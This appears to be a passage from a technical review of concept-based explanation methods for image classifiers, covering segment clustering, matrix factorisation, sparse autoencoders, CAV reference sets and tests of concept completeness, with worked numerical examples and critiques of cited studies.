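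SAM also has weaknesses. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that HU-MCD has difficulty with textures, colours and subtypes of objects. For example, it finds "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but does not separate military from commercial aircraft. ACE's smallest segments capture textures and colours, so replacing SLIC with SAM loses some of the benefit of using three segment sizes. SAM also works less well on unfamiliar kinds of image. *LCE* (2024) finds that the original model does not produce meaningful pieces from ultrasound scans, so it uses a version trained on medical images and guided by heatmaps of the classifier.

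ConEx, from 2026, differs most from ACE because it does not cluster segments. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears" for golden retrievers. GroundedSAM, which combines SAM with a model that finds objects from a description, then searches the images for each attribute. ConEx keeps attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. It computes each CAV as the difference of means between 100 segments with the concept and 100 segments of other concepts, and it uses masking to avoid both grey borders and resizing.

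In one test, replacing the paper's procedure for making CAVs with ACE's, and changing nothing else, lowered the score for revealing the image from 59.2 to 57.5 and raised the score for deleting parts, where lower is better, from 8.3 to 9.6. The new procedure's improvement is real but modest. The filter thresholds matter about as much. Requiring 40% for both frequency and coverage, instead of 15% and 20%, left 1,022 concepts and lowered the first score to 57.4. Looser thresholds of 5% and 10% lowered it to 56.8.

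*ConEx* also introduces two measures of concept quality, and its CAVs score highest on both. The first is the average cosine similarity between a CAV and the activations of new segments that contain the concept. It was 0.59 for CAVs made from whole images and 0.68 for CAVs made from segments, but the test examples were also segments, which favours the second group. The measure also doesn't compare the CAV with segments of other concepts, so a CAV could score well by pointing in a direction that activations share in general. The second measure is the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient of the class logit. A vector equal to the gradient would get a perfect score even if it represented nothing a person could recognise.

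ConEx is unlikely to find a shortcut in the background, because its concepts come from a description of the class and must cover part of the object. Methods that cluster whatever is in the photographs can find such shortcuts. For example, ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for "basketball", and HU-MCD found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog".

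## Finding concepts by factorising activations

ACE puts each segment into exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows both stripes and grass has to count as one or the other. Factorisation instead describes each activation as a sum of several concepts, each with its own strength.

### Strengths and directions

The analyst collects activations in a table A, with one row per image, crop or position and one column per axis of the layer. An algorithm then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

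A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a concept direction. Each row of U gives the strength of each concept in the corresponding row of A. The analyst chooses the number of concepts, often 25 per class, and the algorithm minimizes the sum of squared differences between A and UW.

Suppose a layer has three axes and the rows of W are (2, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 2) for grass. Two concepts then reproduce these three patches exactly, while two clusters do not:

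| Patch | Activation | Row of U (stripes, grass) | Nearest cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1.5, 1) |
| Grass | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1.5, 1) |

K-means is the special case in which each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the rows of W are the cluster centres. The mixed patch has to share a cluster with one of the others. If it shares one with the stripes, the centre of that cluster is (2, 1.5, 1) and the total squared error is 2.5.

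Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the common extraction methods all minimize this error and differ only in what they allow U and W to contain. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both tables. The framework paper compares the methods on ten ImageNet classes, with these results for the last layer of ResNet50:

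| Method | Relative error | Share of zeros in U | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

Instability measures how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. PCA always has the smallest error for a given number of concepts, but its directions follow the variation in the data. If every picture of a class shows a dog's head, the head adds no variation and PCA may miss it. PCA can also subtract one concept from another and produce negative activations, which never occur in a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. NMF can only add concepts, so its directions tend to correspond to parts of objects.

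There can be more than one best factorisation. Suppose stripes and grass always occur together, and the only activations are (4, 3, 2), which is two parts stripes to one part grass, and (2, 3, 4), which is one part stripes to two parts grass. The directions (2, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 2) for grass reconstruct both activations. The activations themselves can also serve as the directions, representing the concepts "mostly stripes" and "mostly grass". Both solutions are non-negative and have zero reconstruction error, so these criteria cannot distinguish between them.

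### ICE and CRAFT

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced ACE's clustering with NMF. Its method, ICE, runs whole images of a class through the network instead of segments or crops, and treats the list of numbers at each position of the activation grid as a separate row of A. A ResNet50 image contributes 49 rows from the last convolutional layer. For a new image, ICE keeps W fixed and solves for U, which contains each concept's strength at each position and can be shown as a coarse heatmap. People name each concept by looking at the images where it is strongest.

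Zhang and colleagues tested how well 157 people could recognise the concepts, using a matching task like the one in the later user studies of ACE. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings but significantly better than k-means only with Inception-V3. The k-means version clustered grid positions instead of segments, so the study compares two ways of grouping the same activations and does not compare ICE with the original ACE.

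CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, also uses NMF but starts from crops. It takes images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, cuts out rectangular crops and enlarges them to the input size. This avoids ACE's grey borders, and many networks are trained on enlarged crops, but the original scale is still lost. CRAFT then averages each crop's activations over all positions, so each crop is one row of A. The CRAFT paper justifies this averaging by claiming that ICE treats grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. But ICE uses the same W at every position, so a single direction can represent both.

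CRAFT can also split a concept that people find hard to interpret. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where things that the network later merges may still be separate. Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Laypeople improved from 61% to 67%, which was just significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with its sub-concept or the larger concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times in four. That preference is weaker evidence, because any narrower group of similar crops is likely to look like a better fit.

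In the test where people learn to predict a network's output, CRAFT outscored ACE even without the heatmaps that its full explanations include to show where each concept appears. Without them, CRAFT scored 1.38 on huskies and wolves, 1.12 on leaves and 0.88 on foxes, compared with 1.15, 1.05 and 0.78 for ACE.

### Which importance scores agree

A concept can help to reconstruct the activations without affecting the prediction, so both methods also need an importance score. ICE averages the slope of the logit along each concept direction, which retains the slope's size, unlike a TCAV score. For a linear head with weights q, the slope along a direction w is w · q. With q = (1, 0.5, −1) for "zebra", the slope is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for stripes and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 for grass. The patch with both has a logit of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, plus any constant.

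CRAFT multiplies the concept strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the logit varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the average variance that remains when all the other strengths are fixed, divided by the total variance. Unlike a slope at one point, it covers large changes and interactions between concepts. When a network predicted a class if exactly one of two concepts was present, both concepts had an uninformative TCAV score of 0.5 for that class. Their Sobol indices also average 0.5 if inputs with only the first concept are as common as inputs with only the second, but a Sobol index of 0.5 means that each concept accounts for half the variance.

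Fel and colleagues point out in the framework paper that any method for scoring pixels can score concepts instead, by treating the strengths in U as the inputs. They prove that four such methods rank concepts identically when the head is linear:

- Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the concept's strength.
- Integrated Gradients multiplies the strength by the average slope on the way from zero to the current strengths.
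- Occlusion sets the strength to zero and measures how far the logit falls.
- RISE multiplies the other strengths by random numbers and averages the logit while the concept keeps its full strength.

With a linear head, the first three all equal strength × slope. (The paper's derivation gives half this value for Integrated Gradients, apparently by mistake, but the ranking is the same.) RISE halves this product and adds the same constant for every concept. Suppose an image contains a third concept, "mane":

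| Concept | Strength | Slope | Strength × slope | RISE | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.125 | 0.27 |
| Stripes | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Grass | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | −1.375 | 0.62 |

Stripes rank first by slope alone, although this image has few of them. Grass ranks first by the Sobol index, because the index measures the size of an effect but does not measure whether the effect is for or against the class.

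The framework paper also proves that the four equivalent methods are optimal on three tests of importance scores, such as how quickly the logit falls as concepts are removed in order. This is unsurprising, because the tests set concept strengths to zero, and with a linear head that removes strength × slope from the logit. The result is still a reason to extract concepts from the layer just before a linear head, where the analyst can calculate their effects exactly.

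### Feeding the reconstruction back

Because UW has the same shape as A, an analyst can feed it into the head and compare the new predictions with the originals to measure what the concepts leave out.

The error in the predictions can be large even when the error in the activations is small. With the weights (1, 0.5, −1), the activation (2, 2, 2) gives a logit of 1. The reconstruction (2.4, 2, 2.4) has a squared error of 0.32 but gives the same logit. The reconstruction (2.2, 2, 1.8) has a smaller squared error, 0.08, but gives a logit of 1.4.

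Zhang and colleagues measured how often the predicted class stayed the same, and how much the logit changed, when the network classified images from reconstructed activations. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF was close behind and k-means was worst. In a test limited to each image's five most likely classes, PCA and NMF reconstructions with at least 30 concepts lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found larger failures with 25 concepts. They chose pictures that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", the network then got only 40% right. Their own method, FACE, adds the change in predictions to the quantity that NMF minimizes:

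½‖A − UW‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q).

The first term is half the sum of squared errors. In the second, p and q are the predicted class probabilities from the original and the reconstructed activations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes, which is zero if the two predictions are identical. It also limits how far the probabilities can differ, by a result called Pinsker's inequality:

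Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ √(2 KL(p ‖ q)).

For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.8, 0.2), the KL divergence is 0.037, so the bound is 0.27. The actual difference is 0.2. The inequality holds for any reconstruction, including those from ICE and CRAFT, so FACE can improve the guarantee only by making the divergence smaller.

Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet, on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that they sorted into three hair colours and "wearing hat". The results for ResNet-34 were:

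| Method | Squared error, ImageNet | KL, ImageNet | KL, COCO | KL, CelebA | Deletion score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| CRAFT | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| FACE | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The deletion score is higher if accuracy falls faster when the most important concepts are removed. FACE had the lowest KL divergence throughout and kept every top prediction correct in the test with trains, but its squared error on ImageNet was larger.

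It is less clear that the penalty caused the improvement. In a separate ImageNet experiment, Bhusal and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, λ, and the KL divergence was 0.302 for every value they tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is practically no penalty, and larger weights worsened the divergence to 0.42 at λ = 0.1 and 1.74 at λ = 10⁵. FACE also differs from CRAFT in how it optimises U and W, which could explain its lead on ImageNet. The penalty is a more plausible cause on CelebA, where faithfulness kept improving up to λ = 10⁵.

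A penalty on predictions also cannot determine which directions are right. The directions for "stripes" and "grass" give the same UW as those for "mostly stripes" and "mostly grass", and so the same predictions and a divergence of zero. For the class "grey hair", FACE highlighted facial features and CRAFT highlighted the hair. Bhusal and colleagues concluded that the network relies on facial features, but a close match between the predictions does not establish this. They also did not test whether people can interpret FACE's concepts.

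### Sparse autoencoders

NMF typically finds a few dozen directions for one class. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands that all classes share, often more than the layer has axes. It is a small network trained to reproduce activations in two steps. The encoder turns an activation a into strengths,

u = max(Ea + b, 0),

where E and b are learned, and the decoder multiplies u by the table of directions W. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping most strengths at zero. The TopK version does this by keeping only the k largest strengths for each activation.

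Sparsity is needed because there are many ways to write the same activation when there are more directions than axes. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written either as 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. A sparse autoencoder should produce the second description, which uses only one direction.

All the methods so far explain an existing network and reconstruct its activations imperfectly. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead put the autoencoder inside the classifier, so that the later layers receive only its reconstruction. The explanation therefore describes this new classifier rather than the original. Reconstruction error now affects the classifier's predictions instead of making the explanation less accurate, and ImageNet accuracy falls by less than three percentage points.

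FaCT's concept contributions add up exactly to the logit. This works because the classifier is a B-cos network, whose layers have no added constants. For a weight vector w of length one, the output is

(w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where cos is the cosine similarity and B is a fixed number. For any one input, the cosine factor is just a number, so the layer multiplies the input by a list of weights. A series of such layers does the same, and the logit is a sum of concept strengths times weights. In one picture, for instance, "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

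The weights depend on the whole input, however, so a concept's contribution can differ from the change in output when that concept is removed. For example, if B = 2, w = (1, 0) and two concepts have strengths 3 and 4, the cosine similarity is 3/5 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first concept contributes all of this and the second contributes nothing, yet removing the second raises the cosine similarity to 1 and the output to 3.

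In practice, contributions were still a good guide to the effect of removing concepts. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance, the logit and accuracy fell faster if they ranked the concepts by FaCT's contributions than by slopes or Sobol indices, especially in early layers. Some of the fall came from a few concepts that contribute to every decision, but FaCT's ranking still did better when they kept those concepts in place. In a study with 38 volunteers, FaCT's concepts were also easier to interpret than the network's individual channels. Sharing concepts across classes also helps explain mistakes. When the network classified a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts such as "ball" and "jersey" contributed to both logits, which methods with separate concepts for each class cannot show directly.

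### Whether the same directions return

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If training again from different random weights gives different directions, an analyst cannot assume that the first set matches the concepts the network uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on language models, using the same data in the same order. They matched the directions one to one between the two runs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of about 32,000 directions on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in a typical run appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear, accurate descriptions.

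A larger test gave a more favourable result. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 directions each on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This result does not contradict that of the smaller test, because the criterion was looser, comparing only the decoder vectors, and the model and number of directions were different.

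The directions that rarely reappeared also had less effect on the language model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of these as of the stable directions, to compensate for their being active less often, and the predictions still worsened much less. Many of the rarely reappearing directions responded to word fragments or punctuation.

These unstable directions were not simply noise, because together they covered a similar region of activation space from run to run, even though the individual directions differed, as with "stripes" and "mostly stripes". Some overlap is expected because the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's. But an artificial dataset with known directions showed the same pattern. Eighty directions spread through a 32-dimensional space reappeared in nearly every run, while 20 directions in a single plane reappeared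 only about a quarter of the time.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the recurring directions disappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the remaining directions could still score highly. An analyst who checks only whether a direction has a sensible name, and not whether it recurs, could therefore find "concepts" in a network that has learned nothing.

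More training does not solve the problem, since about 8% of directions were still unstable after training on ten billion words and word fragments. An older type of autoencoder, which penalizes the total strength of the directions instead of keeping only the k strongest, had almost no unstable directions but explained 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%. For vision models, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes making the directions more stable by tying them to examples in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled directions from several runs, kept those most likely to recur and used them as the starting point for briefly training a new autoencoder. It explained nearly as much of the variation as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable directions, but the analyst has to train several autoencoders.

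## What changes with who chooses the concepts

After ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the class's training images and found a jersey in 48. Someone testing this class with TCAV would probably have collected pictures of balls, hoops and courts, and might not have considered clothing. The network also seemed to predict "basketball" from just pieces of jersey pasted on a blank background, which supports the finding without relying on TCAV scores.

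In the eye-disease study, the concepts were known in advance. Kim and colleagues' network grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the same signs. They used labelled examples, which established what each concept was before the test. An algorithm that extracted concepts might instead have returned a cluster of small red spots, and a doctor would still have had to decide whether they were microaneurysms, small bleeds or a mixture.

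At level 4, the relevant signs had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as doctors would expect, but so did a sign labelled HMA, which is more typical of level 2. The network also often graded level 1 images as level 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted to make it rely less on HMA at level 1. However, the score concerns the level 1 logit, so a high score means that more HMA would push the network towards level 1. Explaining the wrong grades would also require measuring the effect of HMA on the level 2 logit for the same images.

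An analyst can combine the two approaches. After finding the jerseys with ACE, for example, the analyst could collect pictures of jerseys from other sports, with no basketball courts in them, and compute a CAV from those pictures.

### The dataset behind a supplied concept

The examples for a concept also contain whatever else is typical of the collection they come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using examples from two photo collections with labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal. In one experiment, they fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from the object labels, which gives each scene a list of weighted objects. For "hockey arena", the main objects were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.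 For "corn field", the Pascal list included dogs, which appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

CAVs differed just as much. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection, and the average cosine similarity of the pairs was only about 0.08. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. For "rock", the similarity was −0.02, so moving towards "rock" along one CAV would mean moving very slightly away from it along the other.

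Some of this difference may have causes other than the concept images. The reference images also changed, and a classifier's weights depend partly on the unrelated variation it has to cancel, which differs between collections. Comparing two CAVs fitted to separate halves of the same collection would provide a useful baseline. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training data but acknowledge that few collections have concept labels.

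### Reference sets, entangled concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues studied the effect of the reference set on a network that recognises melanoma. They used photographs of skin lesions in which experts had labelled 12 clinical signs, with 70 images per concept. With random photographs as references, the CAVs for these signs were only 50–65% accurate. With photographs in which the sign was absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%. (Schmalwasser and colleagues had found the reverse in chest X-rays.)

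One of the more accurate CAVs, for "regular vascular structures", was most similar to the CAV for "irregular vascular structures", although the two concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both used the same reference photographs, which showed no visible vessels.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first axis of a layer measures how visible the vessels are and the second how regular they are. The average activations are (0, 0) without vessels, (2, 1) with regular vessels and (2, −1) with irregular ones. The table shows the differences of means for two reference sets, and the concept sensitivity (before scaling to length one) if the gradient of the "melanoma" logit is (1, −1):

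| Reference set | CAV, regular | CAV, irregular | Cosine similarity | Sensitivity, regular | Sensitivity, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vessels | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal mix of all three | (0.67, 1) | (0.67, −1) | −0.38 | −0.33 | 1.67 |

Regular vessels raise the logit compared with no vessels but lower it compared with the average picture. Both results are correct, but readers can't tell which comparison was made if a report gives only the concept's name.

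In the melanoma study, irregular signs had high TCAV scores for melanoma with either reference set, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores, because one was inaccurate and the other did not seem to represent the intended concepts. These problems did not show in the scores, which is also a reason for caution about the eye-disease results, where much of the evidence was agreement with medical knowledge.

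A CAV can also represent a second concept that often appears with the first, a problem that Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They built Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes whose colour, texture, form and position they could control. In one version, all combinations were equally likely, and in another, only triangles could be red. They trained a network on each version and computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores at several layers. In the second, "red" did as well, and its CAV was more similar to the one for "triangle".

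Nicolson and colleagues think the second network probably does not use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That result shows that the network does not need red, but its logit could still rise slightly with red. Every red shape in that version is a triangle, so red is evidence for the class, and even a very small positive response would give a high TCAV score. Recolouring one shape at a time and recording the logit would help show whether the network ignores red or responds to it slightly.

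Position can become part of a concept because flattening a layer's activations gives each place in the picture its own axes. To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange a CAV's entries back into the layer's grid and compute the norm of the entries at each position. When all the example stripes were on the left, the norms were large on the left and close to zero on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for "stripes on the left" had a high score, while the scores for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

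An analyst can use CAVs that depend on position to test whether a network treats all positions alike, but a CAV can also become position-dependent by accident if its example images are lopsided. In the skin photographs, the CAV for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAV more accurate, but it remained uneven.

### Concepts that are hard to detect, and lists that are too long

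An explanation such as "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" suggests that the network detects toilets first. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore expected the concepts in an explanation to be easier to detect than the class. They measured both with normalised average precision, which is higher when pictures with the concept rank above the others and is adjusted for how common the concept is. "Bathroom" scored 43%. The five concepts that one method weighted most heavily in explaining "bathroom" all scored lower: toilet 40%, shower 19%, countertop 13%, bathtub 11% and screen door 10%. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes.

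"Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations" concludes that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That rule may be too strict, because a network can combine many weak signals into a prediction more reliable than any of them. If nine independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Comparing how well concepts and classes are learned also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while a linear classifier had to find the concepts in the activations of a network trained for another task. But a concept that is very hard to detect is a poor basis for an explanation, since its concept activation vector (CAV) may represent something else.

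People also have trouble with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave some of them explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts. These participants marked which concepts were present in a picture, saw the resulting scores for four classes and guessed the network's prediction. Others received only example pictures for each class.

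| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60% | 12 seconds |

The concepts helped participants little more than example pictures did, and a longer list took more time without improving their guesses. When participants could choose between explanations of different lengths and saw how accurate each was, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. The limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend therefore partly reflects preference, and people debugging a network might accept more. ACE and CRAFT stay below the limit, with about 25 concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of directions, so it stays below the limit only if the analyst shows a small selection.

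### What extraction leaves to people and settings

Extracted concepts avoid one of these problems, because an algorithm that builds its directions from a layer's activations cannot return a concept that the layer does not encode. But someone still has to name the result. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the labels in their figures, such as "lava" for the class "volcano", as their own subjective interpretation. The people in their user study often disagreed about what to call a cluster. A cluster labelled "jersey", cut from basketball photographs, may also contain arms, numbers or the texture of shiny cloth.

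Software can replace the person who names the concepts. *ConceptScope* gives the language model GPT-4o the images in which a concept is strongest, with the relevant regions marked, and GPT-4o writes a description. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) instead uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space, to choose the best match from a list of 20,000 words. In a test with CAVs for known classes, this method worked for every handwritten digit except "one", which it named "makefile". It also failed for "frog", one of ten classes of ordinary photographs. A plausible wrong name would be much harder to notice than "makefile" when nobody knows the right one.

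The data limit which concepts an algorithm can extract. ACE could find jerseys because nearly every basketball photograph contains one, but the filter that kept them would remove a shortcut present in 1% of the pictures. An analyst who suspects a rare shortcut can collect examples of it from elsewhere, so supplying concepts is the better approach in that case.

The number of concepts and other settings also matter. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions found by autoencoders of different sizes with attributes that people had labelled. One attribute may be spread over several directions, so the method matches it with a group of them. For example, if four pictures show a striped belly, and one direction is active only in the first two and another only in the last two, the two directions together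 find all four. The method starts with the direction that best matches the attribute and adds others that cover the remaining examples, as long as the match improves.

Larger autoencoders matched the labels better, partly because having more directions makes accidental matches more likely. Klotz and colleagues therefore also used pairs of artificial pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid or a striped belly. When the belly changes from solid to striped, a direction in the group for "striped" should switch on, and the group for "solid" should switch off. Larger autoencoders often did worse on this test, and moderate-sized ones were the best compromise. An analyst who judged the concepts only by how well they matched the labels would have chosen too large an autoencoder.

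### Whether the concepts are enough

A list of concepts may be incomplete whether a person or an algorithm chose it, because a person may forget a concept and an algorithm may discard one. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues measures how much of the network's accuracy the listed concepts can recover, and it works for both kinds of list.

To calculate the completeness score, the analyst takes the dot product of each concept direction with the activations at each position in the picture, and sets values below a threshold to zero because they only indicate that the concept is absent. A small network trained for this purpose converts the resulting numbers back into activations. The original head then classifies the picture from these reconstructed activations, and its accuracy goes into the formula for completeness.

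Yeh and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four extracted concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The network was about 90% accurate and guessing is right half the time, so predictions from the concepts alone were about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 89% accurate. To test whether the concepts affect the network's predictions, they added five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review. Positive reviews originally had an average score of 0.52. Phrases from the two negative concepts lowered it to 0.10 and 0.36, and phrases from the two positive ones raised it to 0.59 and 0.68.

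Completeness is a score for the whole list of concepts. ConceptSHAP, the importance score that Yeh and colleagues propose, divides it among the concepts by averaging how much each one adds over every order in which the concepts could join the list. The network in the earlier example predicts a class when exactly one of two concepts is present. If each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other, knowing only one gives a completeness of 0 and knowing both gives 1. Each concept therefore adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full completeness.

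A high completeness does not show that the network uses the concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for one concept that is present or absent and a network with two possible outputs, the main term of the score is

½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c]| P(c).

The sum is over two cases, concept present and concept absent. P(c) is how common each case is, and E[h | c] is the network's average output in that case, with its two possible outputs coded as 1 and −1.

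Suppose a network predicts "basketball" for half of a set of pictures, and jerseys appear in 96% of those and 4% of the others. The average output is then 0.92 with a jersey and −0.92 without one, so the formula gives ½ + ½ × 0.92 = 0.96. This is how often one can correctly guess the prediction from whether a jersey is present. It would be the same for a network that responded only to the ball.

Longer lists of concepts also tend to score higher on completeness. Without the threshold, a list with as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions would determine every activation exactly, even if the directions were random. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it shows that the list leaves out something the predictions depend on. A high score means little unless the list is short and people can recognise the concepts.

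### Concepts supplied as text

Collecting images for every concept is slow, so several methods use written descriptions instead. CLIP makes this possible because it gives an image and a suitable caption similar vectors. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, write several captions for each concept and average their CLIP vectors.

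The result lies in CLIP's space rather than in the activation space of the network under study, so the analyst has to connect the two. Canizales and colleagues run a set of unlabelled pictures through both networks and fit a matrix W and a constant d that minimise the average of

‖Wa + d − u‖²,

where a is a picture's activation in the network under study and u is its CLIP vector. They fit a second map in the opposite direction. If its matrix is V and t is a direction in CLIP's space, the matching direction in activation space is Vt. The constant plays no part, because it cancels when one point is subtracted from another.

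*TextCAVs* (2024) replaces ordinary CAVs with directions obtained from text and computes concept sensitivity as usual. Once the maps exist, testing a new concept requires only a sentence describing it. In the basketball case, an analyst could quickly try dozens of guesses, including clothing.

The approach adds new sources of error. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of its space, and Canizales and colleagues subtract an average from each kind to reduce the gap. *LG-CAV* (2024) criticises an early version, Text2Concept, for relying on a single linear map without adjusting it to individual concepts. A concept's text vector also includes whatever else CLIP associates with the words. Canizales and colleagues found that a network could still predict "ship" when they kept only the concept "harbour" and erased all the others on their list. This may be because the network relies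 on harbours, or because the text vector for "harbour" also contains a good deal of "ship". The analyst still has to choose the vocabulary, and any concept missing from it remains untested.

Another option is to generate the concept images from text. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, did this for 41 concepts with three image generators and compared the resulting CAVs with those from real photographs. The average cosine similarity was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator. This is far higher than the 0.08 between ADE20k and Pascal, but they computed both CAVs with the same references and with a method based on the difference of means, either of which could raise the similarity.

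The generated pictures were too uniform. Within a concept, their average CLIP similarity was between 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.74 for real pictures. The similarity between real and generated pictures was 0.67–0.71, only slightly lower than among the real ones, so the generated pictures seem to show roughly the right concept.

The importance scores also differed, by about 0.04 on average. When Astolfi and colleagues edited the concept out of the class's pictures, the scores from real photographs changed by about as much, 0.03 on average. Generated examples may therefore be good enough for a first search, but an analyst should repeat any important result with real photographs.

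### Tests with known answers

A fair comparison of supplied and extracted concepts requires a network for which the right concepts are known. Pahde and colleagues came close to this in 2025 with their timestamp test, in which CRAFT's best component ranked between the two kinds of supplied CAV. How a supplied CAV was computed therefore mattered as much as where the concept came from. However, the test covers only one concept, and it favors CRAFT because its best component was picked using the right answer, which an analyst would not have.

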